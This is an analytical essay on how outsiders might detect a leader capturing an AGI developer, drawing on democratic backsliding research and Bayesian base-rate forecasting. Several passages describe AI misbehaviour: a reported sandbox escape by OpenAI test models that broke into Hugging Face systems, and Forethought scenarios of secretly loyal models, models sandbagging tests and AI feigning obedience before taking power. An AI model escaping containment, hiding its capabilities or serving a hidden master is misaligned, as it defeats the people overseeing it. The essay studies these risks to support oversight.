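# Early-warning indicators of capture inside an AGI developer

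## What capture of an AI developer is, and the checks it removes

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Boards, committees, published rules and regulators are supposed to limit what the leaders of these companies can do with it. Capture happens when a leader or small group gains so much control of a developer that these formal checks can no longer limit or reverse it. This differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry gains a hold over the agency that supervises it. Outsiders will rarely see capture directly, but they can look for indicators, which are observable facts, such as a resignation or a rewritten charter, that are more likely if capture is under way than if it is not.

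A check is a person, body or rule, inside or outside the developer, that allows people to discover, challenge and stop a decision. All three are necessary, because a committee cannot veto a model it doesn't know about, and a team that knows about a decision but can only write memos depends on somebody else to stop it.

### The checks at a frontier developer

Each of the companies building the most capable models has a different set of checks. OpenAI's are the easiest to examine from outside because California and Delaware reviewed its October 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its promises appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which is the source for the OpenAI examples below unless another is cited.

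- The board of directors sees what management reports to it, can question those reports, and can dismiss the chief executive.
- A trust or foundation above the board learns mostly through the directors it chooses and acts by replacing them; the OpenAI foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- A safety committee of directors reviews how the company develops and releases models, and OpenAI's can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
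- An oversight team, meaning staff whose job is to find or limit risks from the developer's own models or conduct, sees the technical detail but may only advise, as with the internal group that OpenAI (2025) described as making recommendations to leadership.
- An external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews risk reports, learns what the developer lets it examine and can object, but has no power of its own to stop a release.
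- A safety framework, the developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, gives everyone else a standard to hold a decision against, and it stops a release only when someone with authority enforces it.
- Staff learn of decisions by carrying them out, and they can object, refuse, resign or go public.
- Regulators learn what a law or agreement obliges the developer to disclose and can take it to court; California's attorney general must get 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission.

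Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar promise to be notified before significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Advance notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives a regulator time to act before a change takes effect.

Few of these checks are complete on their own. The safety committee can halt a release, but it has little to act on without the findings of evaluators and oversight teams. There is some evidence that OpenAI's committee does act. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. The campaign also noted that in September 2026 every member of the foundation's board except Kolter sat on the company's board. The two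 boards are formally separate checks, but anyone who won over their shared members would have won over both.

### Executive aggrandizement, in states and in companies

Political scientists have studied a similar process in governments. Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls it executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders "weaken checks on executive power one by one" through votes, decrees and new laws until opponents can no longer challenge what the leaders want. This is now more common than the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

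Turkey is one of her main examples. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, after which the president could name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the High Council of Judges directly, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Voters or elected officials approved every step.

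Bermeo gives several reasons why opponents struggle against this. Changes to electoral commissions and voter registration are too obscure to bring out crowds, so a slow slide lacks the "bright spark" that a coup provides. Bad intent is hard to prove because established democracies routinely rewrite such laws too. The institutions under attack often have real faults, which makes them awkward to defend. The leader may also be acting defensively. The three elected presidents before Ecuador's Rafael Correa were all driven from office early, and Bermeo reads his policies as a predictable reaction to this.

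Most of this carries over to a company. Committee mandates and reporting lines are at least as obscure as electoral law, and a board vote makes a change look legitimate, as a referendum did for Erdoğan's. Companies reorganise all the time, so there is always a possible innocent explanation, and it is usually true. The defensive motive carries over too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned days later. A chief executive who has been dismissed once has an ordinary reason to want a different board, even without any wider plan.

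The analogy is weaker in other respects. Nobody expects a company to be a democracy, and a chief executive starts with more authority over the organisation than a president has over a country, so there are fewer checks to remove. A company is also subject to a state whose courts can reverse its leaders' actions, at least while the state knows what is happening. Bermeo takes some comfort from the fact that gradual backsliding leaves elections in place, which opponents can use to regain power. The closest equivalent in a company is the power to appoint directors.

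When capture is gradual, no obvious moment marks its completion. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research group Forethought, says of Venezuela that people near the end of such a process may agree that an executive coup has happened, but that the moment it happened is fuzzy. For a company, a usable test is whether anyone could still reverse a decision over the leader's objection, and would hear of it in time. If nobody could, capture is complete, perhaps long before anything public confirms it. The clearest confirmation would be open defiance, in which leaders publicly refuse or plainly ignore a binding decision by a body meant to check them. Outsiders can date open defiance, so it is easier than capture to forecast and to score forecasts against. However, a thorough capture might never produce open defiance, because a compliant board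 makes no decisions that anyone needs to defy.

### Drift, reorganisation and loss of control

A developer can become greedier or less careful while every check on it stays intact. OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, which Not For Private Gain calls a major loss for the public. This was not capture, because two attorneys general examined the plan and secured 20 concessions, and the foundation kept its power over the company's directors. If directors approve a more commercial policy with full information and could reverse it next month, the company has drifted but has not been captured. The distinction is less clear when they approve it because management has told them little. Their vote is then weak evidence that the check still works.

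An ordinary reorganisation moves people around but leaves someone able to do the old job. If a company dissolves a safety team and spreads its members among the product groups, the change is ordinary if someone still gets the same test results and can still take an objection to a person with the power to stop a release. The company's announcement will probably not settle this, since the company would describe the change in much the same words either way.

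Loss of control over the AI differs from capture because the system acts against the wishes of everyone at the company, including its leaders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. This containment failure is relevant to capture only because it raises questions about the checks, such as whether anyone had told the safety committee about earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain found no public answer.

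### A founder who never had a check to remove

Capture means gaining control, so the term doesn't clearly fit a founder who has held most of the votes from the start. Such a founder picks the directors and can replace any who object. No check has disappeared, but the board can no more stop the founder than a captured board could.

It seems best to say that this company never had a working board check, and then to look at what else constrains the founder. Staff, evaluators, a safety framework and regulators may all still do so, and a founder who disables them has captured the company in the full sense. Most indicators detect change, so a board that was always powerless will produce no warning signs, and their absence should not reassure anyone. Founder control also doesn't reveal much about intent, because it is common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United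 States had more than one class of stock, according to figures cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Anthropic falls somewhere in between. According to Lichtenberg's description of its October 2026 stock-market filing, the seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Another share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The founders' share decides the remaining seats, and it lapses if the number of founders in the joint company stays below three for 90 days.

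According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust elected four of the seven directors before the listing, common shareholders elected two, and preferred investors elected one. So the founders have gained voting power, partly at investors' expense, and the trust has kept its majority. This is not capture as long as the trust can use its majority against the founders' wishes, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees vote with them. The pre-listing certificate that loops examined contained no such override, and loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

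One check can also weaken another. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to seat its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

### Why the stakes rise with AI

Founders have long dominated companies, but they have still needed other people to run them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) studies how a small group might use AI to seize a state. It describes three risk factors that could change this reliance on other people, all of which can begin inside an AI developer.

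Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. Today a leader needs engineers and lawyers, who may refuse, leak or resign. Davidson argues on AXRP that needing helpers also forces people who seek power to justify themselves in terms their supporters can accept. A leader who replaces those helpers with obedient AI removes the check they provide, without any vote. This can happen without a plot, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, where a company builds AI to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers ask for ethical limits, but management argues successfully that limits would hurt productivity, and the finished system will do anything that isn't illegal.

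An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Forethought describes how this might spread. A chief executive orders obedient AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the next model, that model builds it into its successor, and eventually an army or ministry deploys a later model with the same allegiance. Evaluators might miss it, either because their own AI is weaker than the developer's or because they cannot see enough of the training data. In April 2025, Forethought judged that doing this unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take a lot of technical work. Automated AI research would do much of that work.

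Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities nobody else has, in fields such as weapons design, hacking or political strategy. Executives could demand unmonitored use of the strongest model, arguing that it would make them more productive. If the model were secretly loyal to them, they could also have it underperform in tests to hide how capable it is. The three factors reinforce each other. For example, exclusive access to a model with superior AI research skills makes a secret loyalty easier to plant and harder for anyone else to find.

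All of this requires AI far more capable than that of April 2025, especially AI that can do AI research. Developers are aiming for that. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as putting "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, at the core of its business plan. Solving AI control would not remove the danger. Forethought argues that leaders could stage a coup with AI that truly obeys them, or with AI that only pretends to obey and later takes power for itself.

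Forethought accepts that a leader could abolish many of its proposed safeguards, a worry that 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also raises. Forethought argues that these safeguards would still offer some protection, because some are controlled by others, such as the terms of a government contract, and because many people would seek power only if they had an easy opportunity. A leader who has to dismantle a check first may also leave traces that observers could notice.

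### What Davidson would track

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview, the host asked Davidson what one could measure to see an AI-enabled coup coming. "I don't think I have an amazing answer," he replied, and then went through what came to mind:

- the gap in capability between the top developers, and between them and open-source models;
- how far companies share their capabilities with the public or, failing that, with several trusted institutions, such as political parties and parts of government;
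- economic concentration, including the revenues of particular AI companies;
- how much of government and the armed forces AI has automated, and how well the guardrails on those systems hold;
- whether Congress, the courts or the public can see how companies and the executive branch use dangerous capabilities such as weapons research.

He added the standard measures of democratic health, including press freedom, censorship and surveillance. When asked for a number, he guessed a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% based on existing political trends without AI. He said much of his worry came from expecting rapid AI progress under weak constraints, not from the indicators.

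Davidson's list measures how exposed a society is and how much a captured developer could do with its position, but it is much less useful for telling whether a particular company is being captured. Two developers with the same revenue, technical lead and military contracts would score alike on nearly everything in it, even if one had a working safety committee and the other had stopped briefing its committee. The closest item is transparency, by which Davidson means what Congress, the courts and the public can see of dangerous uses. A chief executive could withhold information from the company's own directors without changing what those outsiders see.

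## Which checks tend to weaken first

Open defiance is easier to forecast than capture itself, but people could still argue about which decisions were binding and whether anyone ignored them.

### A test for open defiance

A stricter test would count an event as open defiance only if all of the following are true:

- A board, committee, court or other body made a specific decision that bound the developer's leaders by law, by the company's own charter or by a signed agreement.
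- The leaders knew about the decision.
- The decision was still in force, meaning that the body had not withdrawn it and no court had suspended or overturned it.
- The leaders announced that they would not comply, did what the decision forbade, or let its deadline pass without acting.

For example, it would be open defiance if OpenAI released a model after its safety committee had halted the release, if a chief executive stayed in the job after the board had lawfully voted to dismiss them, or if a developer continued a training run after an outside body had used an agreed right to stop it.

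Much that looks like defiance would fail this test. Leaders who ignore an external evaluator's objection may be reckless, but they are not disobeying an order, because the evaluator was only giving advice. Nor are leaders defying a decision when they challenge it in court, persuade directors to change their minds, or replace directors under the ordinary rules. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 would not qualify, because he came back under an agreement with the board. The pressure that produced the agreement is some evidence of who held power, but it was not a refusal to obey.

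A forecast also needs a date. The natural choice is the day leaders broke the decision or announced that they would, even if the public learns of it months later. Anyone writing a forecasting question should therefore allow time after the deadline for evidence to come out and say in advance what evidence would settle the question, such as a court filing or a director's public statement.

### Checks that survive only on paper

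A check may stop affecting leaders' actions well before anyone defies it. For example, a committee may still meet and vote while the company does what it would have done anyway.

Political scientists measure the same thing in governments. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to score its institutions. *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit, 2026) reproduces some of the questions. One asks how often the government complies with important high court decisions "with which it disagrees". Another asks how often the court's rulings on matters the government cares about merely reflect the government's wishes. The first question measures open defiance, which a government doesn't need if its court never issues rulings it dislikes.

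These questions also apply to a developer. An observer can ask when the safety committee last made a decision the chief executive had opposed, and what the company did next. If nobody can name an occasion, the committee may be a formality, or it may have agreed with management. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee twice requested a delay and met no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee can change a decision, but weaker evidence about what would happen if leaders objected, since on his account they didn't.

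V-Dem gets around this by asking how likely the legislature would be to investigate and reach an unfavourable conclusion if the executive did something illegal or unethical. Former directors and staff could answer the equivalent question about a developer even if no scandal had ever tested it.

### What declining democracies lose first

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, used V-Dem's data to look for a typical order of decline. They studied all 69 completed episodes of substantial decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021, leaving out 12 that were still under way. They followed 31 indicators, each scored from 0 to 4. Seven measure oversight by other state institutions, such as courts and legislatures, 13 concern the media and civil society, and 11 concern elections and parties.

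The researchers use pairwise domination analysis, a method from evolutionary biology that compares indicators two at a time. If voting rights score higher than judicial independence in more than half of the observations, voting rights "dominate" judicial independence, and the researchers infer that judicial independence fell first. An indicator's final score is the number of indicators that dominate it minus the number it dominates, so a high score suggests an early decline. Years in which no indicator changed count as a single observation, so that slow episodes don't outweigh fast ones.

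From Juan Linz's classic work on democratic breakdown, Sato and colleagues expected the media and civil society to weaken first. Instead, oversight by state institutions had the highest average score, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. There is a lot of overlap between these groups, as a selection of their scores shows:

| Indicator | Episodes ending in breakdown | Episodes democracy survived |
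|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 23 | 9 |
| Journalists' freedom from harassment | 22 | 29 |
| Legislature investigates in practice | 20 | 10 |
| High court independence | 14 | 13 |
| Government compliance with the high court | 6 | 9 |
| Autonomy of the election authority | 5 | −3 |
| Free and fair elections | −11 | 3 |
| Suffrage | −24 | −23 |

"Executive oversight" here means the likelihood that a body outside the legislature, such as an ombudsman or a comptroller general, would investigate officials and rule against them.

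In the two high court rows, the court's independence ranks as an earlier loss than compliance with its rulings in countries where democracy broke down. That would fit governments that kept obeying courts they had already weakened. If company leaders behave the same way, a check will usually become a formality before anyone openly defies it.

The order also depended on circumstances. Since 1994, the typical decline has been executive aggrandizement by an elected leader, whereas earlier waves had more coups and invasions. In these recent episodes, which are probably the part of the data most relevant to a company, courts came earlier in the order and the media and civil society came later. However, in countries with more democratic experience than average, academic freedom and civil society came earlier. Sato and colleagues suggest that leaders who face strong institutions begin with easier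 targets.

There is a serious problem with reading these scores as a sequence, because the method compares levels, not dates. Suppose suffrage stays at 4 throughout an episode while executive oversight stays at 2. Neither has declined, but the method would still rank oversight as the earlier loss. In the data, executive oversight averaged 2.06 and suffrage 3.95, and ranking all 31 indicators by their averages gives almost the same order as the published one. Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026) accept in *Chains in episodes of democratization* that this kind of analysis cannot show the sequence within a particular episode. Four of the five researchers also worked on the 2022 study.

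Another reason elections look slow to weaken is that several of their scores stay fixed from one election to the next. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that in the United States, the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 while the electoral scores held steady. But those electoral scores still described the 2024 election.

Wunsch and Blanchard (2022) reach a different conclusion about what weakens first. In *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, they traced 79 countries that became democracies from 1974 onwards. They found no universal template for decline, but attacks on the media and civil society dominated several of the patterns. In one group of eight countries, almost nothing else weakened, which they see as a possible early warning of wider decline. Media censorship is also the most common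 tactic today. Nord and colleagues found it in 32 of the 44 countries now in decline, although this doesn't show that it comes early.

The view that elections weaken late has reasonable support, but it is much less clear whether oversight bodies weaken before journalists and campaigners do.

### How well the order predicts the outcome

Democracy broke down in 62 of the 69 episodes and survived in seven, including those that began in Ecuador in 2007 and South Korea in 2008. Sato and colleagues compared the two groups and got two results that support different conclusions.

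The indicators declined in nearly the same order in democracies that survived and in those that did not. Plotting each indicator's score in the first group against its score in the second gives a line with a slope of 0.88, and the scores in one group account for about 80% of the variation in the other. An observer who recognised the typical order would have learned that a decline was under way, but very little about how it would end. Similarly, Morrison and colleagues examined 377 episodes in which autocracies liberalised and found little correlation between the order of reforms and a successful transition to democracy.

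However, executive oversight, the legislature's power to investigate and the autonomy of the election authority ranked noticeably earlier in the democracies that broke down. Sato and colleagues conclude that episodes that begin with cuts to these checks typically end in breakdown, and that such cuts may be an important warning sign. When they count every year separately, the results for oversight and investigation hold up, but the result for election authorities mostly disappears.

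Both results are worth including in a forecast, but neither is strong evidence. With only seven survivors, one or two unusual countries could produce a difference of this size. Nearly 90% of all the episodes ended in breakdown, so "typically ended in breakdown" describes most episodes however they began. Comparing levels is a problem here too, because the surviving democracies may have had stronger oversight from the start. In that case, the lesson would be about how strong a check is rather than when it weakens.

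The team's 2025 revision of the study, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues), covers 63 episodes up to 2022. It reports the same general order, which is again remarkably similar whether or not democracy survived. It also confirms that the media and civil society decline later in recent episodes than in older ones. Neither version's abstract mentions the link between early cuts to oversight and eventual breakdown, so its absence from the newer abstract doesn't suggest that the team has dropped it.

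van Lit asks a different question, which is whether a strong check stops a decline from starting at all. The study covers 50 episodes since 1990 in which an elected leader drove the decline. For each one, van Lit looked for a real country in the same region that had closely resembled it for two years on related institutions but had not gone on to decline. Only the institution under test was free to differ. To test the legislature's power to investigate, for instance, van Lit paired Hungary just before its decline began in 2006 with Albania in 2013 and 2014. If that power protects democracy, the countries that avoided decline should have had more of it.

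Across 21 such tests, only lower ideological polarisation consistently reduced the odds of decline. No single formal institution did, whether van Lit measured its rules or how it worked in practice. These results don't prove that formal checks are useless, because the samples were small, and van Lit warns against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The test of executive oversight, which matters most here, had the worst matches, with only 13 of its 41 pairs meeting the study's standard of similarity.

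Checks may work better in combination. In *What halts democratic erosion*, Laebens and Lührmann (2021) studied Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where leaders began to erode democracy and then stopped. The leaders stopped when civil society pressed them at the same time as voters, rival politicians or state institutions did, often during an economic downturn or a corruption scandal. For a developer, this suggests asking whether the remaining checks could still act together. For example, stopping capture may require both staff who tell the board what is happening and a board that can act on what they say.

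### A tentative order for an AI developer

If developers resemble declining democracies, their checks might weaken in this order:

1. **Information and investigation.** Directors, safety committees and oversight teams receive less, receive it later, or lose the ability to look into things for themselves. This corresponds to executive oversight and legislative investigation.
2. **Staff and outside critics.** Objecting becomes more costly for employees, and evaluators or journalists find it harder to learn anything. This corresponds to pressure on the media and civil society.
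3. **The power to remove leaders.** The people who could dismiss the chief executive lose their votes, or their seats go to allies. This corresponds to elections.

Open defiance would come after all of these, if it came at all.

The hypothesis that briefings and investigations weaken before control over board appointments rests on analogy, and there is no set of captured AI developers to test it on. Given the weaknesses in the V-Dem studies, the best argument for it is probably that a chief executive can shorten a briefing or reassign an investigator without a vote, and few outsiders would notice, while changing who appoints the directors usually takes formal steps that lawyers, shareholders and sometimes regulators will see. Changing the appointment rules is also easier once the people who might object know less or have left.

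The power to remove leaders matters most for recovery, even if it is the last to weaken. According to Nord and colleagues, Mauritius had dropped below V-Dem's threshold for democracy in 2023, but voters changed the government in 2024 and the country was a democracy again by 2025. A developer whose directors have been poorly informed for a year can recover similarly if somebody independent can still replace its leaders.

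Some developers will probably not follow this order. Where the formal checks are strong, leaders may start with staff and critics, as leaders in established democracies seem to. At a company whose founder has always controlled the board, the power to remove the leader never existed. A failed attempt to dismiss a chief executive could also make the last step come earlier, because the directors who tried may have to leave as part of the settlement.

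The analogy with states may fail. A company can move much faster than a state, replacing most of its board in days, and there are so few frontier developers that there may be no typical order in which their checks weaken. Observers should therefore take seriously a change in who can remove the leaders, even if they have seen no earlier signs.

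## How much one warning sign can tell

A change at a developer is weaker evidence of capture if the same change often happens where no capture is under way. Healthy companies also lose safety staff and rewrite their policies. If capture is rare, most alarms will be false even from a fairly good sign.

### The arithmetic of a rare event

The base rate is how often an event happens in comparable cases, before anyone considers a particular sign. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears when capture is under way than when it is not. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. It is simplest with odds, where a 2% chance becomes 2 to 98, or 1 to 49:

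odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that capture is under way in 2 of every 100 developer-years (a developer-year is one developer watched for one year). A sign such as a safety leader's resignation appears in 60% of the years with capture and 30% of the years without it. Its likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so seeing it doubles the odds of capture from 1:49 to 2:49, which raises the chance from 2% to about 4%.

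Counting cases gives the same answer. On average, the sign appears in 1.2 of the years with capture and in 29.4 of the years without it. Although the sign doubles the chance of capture, 29.4 of every 30.6 alarms, or about 24 in 25, are still false. The sign's absence lowers the chance only from 2% to about 1.2%.

Several weak signs can add up if they are independent, meaning that one sign doesn't make the others more likely, either at captured companies or at healthy ones. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds of capture by eight, which raises the chance from about 2% to about 14%.

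However, signs often share a cause. Suppose a developer loses a large investor and cuts costs. A safety leader resigns, the testing budget shrinks, and outside evaluators get less time with the next model. If these three signs always occur together, the second and third add no information, and the chance of capture is still about 4%. In most real cases, the chance will be between 4% and 14%. How much a new sign adds depends on how much more often it appears in captured companies than in healthy ones, among companies that already show the earlier signs. When several signs clearly have one cause, it is safest to count them as one.

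A single sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance of capture to about 17%, more than the three independent weak signs do together. The best way to find such signs is to look for things that rarely happen at healthy companies. If the sign in the example appeared in every captured year instead of 60% of them, its likelihood ratio would rise only to 3.3, and the chance of capture to about 6%. If it appeared in 6% of healthy years instead of 30%, the ratio would be 10. However, very rare signs may miss most captures. A sign that appears in 10% of captured years and 1% of healthy ones also has a ratio of 10, but it is absent from nine captured years in ten.

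Before looking at the evidence, observers should write down the base rate they are assuming and how often they would expect the sign in an ordinary year. After a dramatic resignation, it is easy to remember every earlier departure as suspicious and hard to judge fairly how many would have happened anyway.

### How forecasters of rare events have fared

Political scientists have much more data on failing states than anyone has on AI developers. One of their best-known models comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reports 141 outbreaks of instability, such as civil wars and collapses of democracy, in about 7,500 country-years. That is a base rate of 1.9%, close to the 2% in the invented example.

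Their model needs only four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours are in armed conflict, and whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority. The researchers tested how well an analyst could have used the model each year from 1995 to 2004, with data from two years earlier. Flagging the riskiest fifth of countries would have caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks and raised 233 false alarms. A flagged country had about a 7% chance of an outbreak, compared with 1.7% for all countries. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.5.

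The model looks far more powerful in the samples used to build it. In those samples, 87% of the cases in the highest tenth of risk went on to have an outbreak, compared with roughly 11% in the 1995–2004 test. Much of the gap comes from the base rate. The researchers matched each outbreak with three stable cases, so a quarter of the cases in their sample were outbreaks. Anyone who studies a few famous corporate scandals alongside a few healthy companies will overrate warning signs in the same way.

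Some alarms that look false may just be early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of countries that enter the highest tenth of risk have an outbreak within five years, and nearly 70% within ten.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A likelihood ratio estimated from today's AI developers could also become inaccurate, particularly if leaders learn which signs outsiders are watching.

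Accuracy, meaning the share of all forecasts that are right, can be very misleading for rare events. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast when leaders would lose or gain power outside their country's rules, through coups, revolts or assassinations. Their model was 99.2% accurate in its test period. But such a change occurred in only eight of the 3,772 country-months, so a forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been 99.8% accurate. The more informative figures are the share of changes the model caught (about a quarter) and the share of its alarms that came within six months of a change (about half).

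A forecaster can catch more events by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but false alarms then rise quickly. *Toward a New Generation of Conflict Prediction* (2013) gives an example with 33 outbreaks of conflict. With the threshold at a predicted probability of 50%, the alarms caught two outbreaks and none were false. At 10% they caught 15 outbreaks, with 256 false alarms, and at 5% they caught 21, with 508 false alarms.

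Coup forecasts show the same pattern. On the website Predictive Heuristics, Andreas Beger and Michael Ward report a test on the years 2010 to 2019, when 1.2% of country-years had a coup attempt. Given one country-year with an attempt and one without, their model ranked the one with the attempt as riskier 81% of the time. But averaged over possible thresholds, only about 5% of its alarms were correct, which is four times the rate expected by chance. Their 2017 forecasts, in Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, gave even the riskiest country, Burundi, only a 12% chance of an attempt.

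*State Fragility*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper, describes a model that does somewhat better on the ranking test, at 88% for 2020 to 2022. Its predictions depend more on lasting differences between countries, such as weak governance, than on recent shocks, so it is better at predicting where a coup might happen than when. Similarly, it is probably easier to tell which AI developer has weak checks than in which year somebody will exploit them.

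Coup models may also be poorly suited to detecting gradual capture. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries, missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil two years later. The students say that models like theirs, which rely on conditions such as military influence, cannot detect the gradual misuse of institutions. They also suggest comparing a country's risk with its own historical average. The same kind of comparison would help with developers, since some lose senior staff every year and others almost never do.

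Similar arithmetic applies to detecting accounting fraud. The F-score, a well-known tool that Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011, uses a company's accounts to estimate the probability that it has seriously misstated its results, then divides this by the average probability for all companies. A score of 2 therefore means twice the average risk, which would still be only 1% if one company in 200 misstated its results each year. The score also relies on cases in which the US securities regulator took action, so a high score for a company whose fraud was never caught looks like a false alarm. Undetected captures would distort the record of any warning sign in the same way.

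### Counting facts or asking experts

All these figures assume that researchers can agree on whether the event happened. That is difficult for democratic decline, and it will be for capture too. Most democracy ratings, including V-Dem's, depend at least partly on experts' judgement, and they show a marked global decline. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. One explanation they consider is that experts now judge the same conduct more harshly, perhaps because they constantly hear that democracy is failing.

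V-Dem researchers replied that whether democracy has declined depends on how one defines and measures it. Objective indicators leave less room for bias, but they miss more of what matters. For example, a government can frighten journalists into silence while still holding elections that it sometimes loses.

*Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* welcomes Little and Meng's work, arguing that disappointed observers had mistaken the end of democracy's expansion for a decline. Even V-Dem's count of democracies fell only from 96 to 90 between 2016 and 2022. This is compatible with a larger fall in its ratings, because a country can become much less democratic and still count as a democracy.

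In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues propose testing for bias by mapping observable facts onto the experts' scores. If the scores then fell while the facts stayed the same, the comparison alone could not show whether the experts had become harsher or were seeing something that the facts leave out.

Separate evidence shows that experts can be too pessimistic. Little, in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, compared forecasts from experts surveyed by the monitoring project Bright Line Watch with what happened for 69 events that would have harmed American democracy. The experts were highly pessimistic. The average event had 254 forecasts, so the pessimism was not due to having too few experts. Averaging removes errors that individuals make separately, but not errors they share.

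Expert scores for AI developers would probably be more vulnerable to this than V-Dem's. The field is small, its members read the same news and talk to each other, and many have worked for the companies they would be judging or for competitors. One alarming story could lower a developer's scores for its board, safety team and openness at once, and an observer who treated these as three independent signs would be counting that story three times.

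Relying only on objective facts would also be a mistake. A safety committee can keep meeting on schedule after it has become a formality, and leaders can maintain whatever outsiders measure. The judgement of people with inside knowledge is valuable because only they are likely to notice when this happens.

A sensible compromise is to ask experts narrow questions about events, such as whether the committee received the test results before the last release, and how they know the answers. Their overall impressions should go in a separate column. If the impressions get worse while the answers about events stay the same, observers should find out why before raising their estimate. Having the same experts rescore some old cases each year would also help show whether their standards have changed.

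### Choosing a base rate for AI developers

Nobody has measured a base rate of capture at AI developers. Only a few companies are at the frontier, their histories are short, and no agreed list of captures exists to count. Any figure has to come from a reference class, a set of cases that seem similar enough to stand in for the missing data.

- **Coups** are well documented, and Beger and Ward's data give a rate of 1.2% a year for attempts and 0.7% for successes. But most coups are sudden and remove a leader, whereas capture is often gradual and frees a leader from restraint.
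- **Irregular changes of leader** happened 45 times in 13 years across up to 168 countries, according to Beger and colleagues, or in roughly 2% of country-years. They have the same drawback as coups.
- **Shifts towards authoritarian rule** are a closer match. *Varieties of Forecasts*, from V-Dem, predicts the risk of these shifts two years ahead for 169 countries, and its examples include the slow declines of Hungary and Poland. However, any rate based on V-Dem's ratings inherits the dispute about expert bias.
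- **Accounting fraud** happens inside companies and involves leaders who deceive their own boards and auditors. But it is usually about money, and a chief executive can commit fraud while the board keeps its power to dismiss them.

The political rates are mostly between 1% and 2% a year, which makes 2% a reasonable starting point, although a weak one. The true rate for developers could be higher, because a company has fewer checks than a state and control of advanced AI is an unusually large prize. It could be lower because courts and regulators can still intervene. The sensible response is to try several base rates and see how much the answer changes:

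| Assumed base rate | After one sign with a ratio of 2 | After three independent signs with a ratio of 2 | After one sign with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 2% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 53% |

Two observers could agree about everything a company has done, and about how strong a sign of capture it is, but put the chance of capture at 5% and 53% because they started from different base rates. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should therefore include the base rate, so that readers can replace it with their own.

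## Departures of safety leaders and directors

In the invented example above, a safety leader's resignation doubled the estimated odds of capture. Real resignations are probably weaker evidence. Nobody has measured how often they come before capture at an AI developer, but good research on company directors who leave unexpectedly can help interpret the resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What follows a surprise departure

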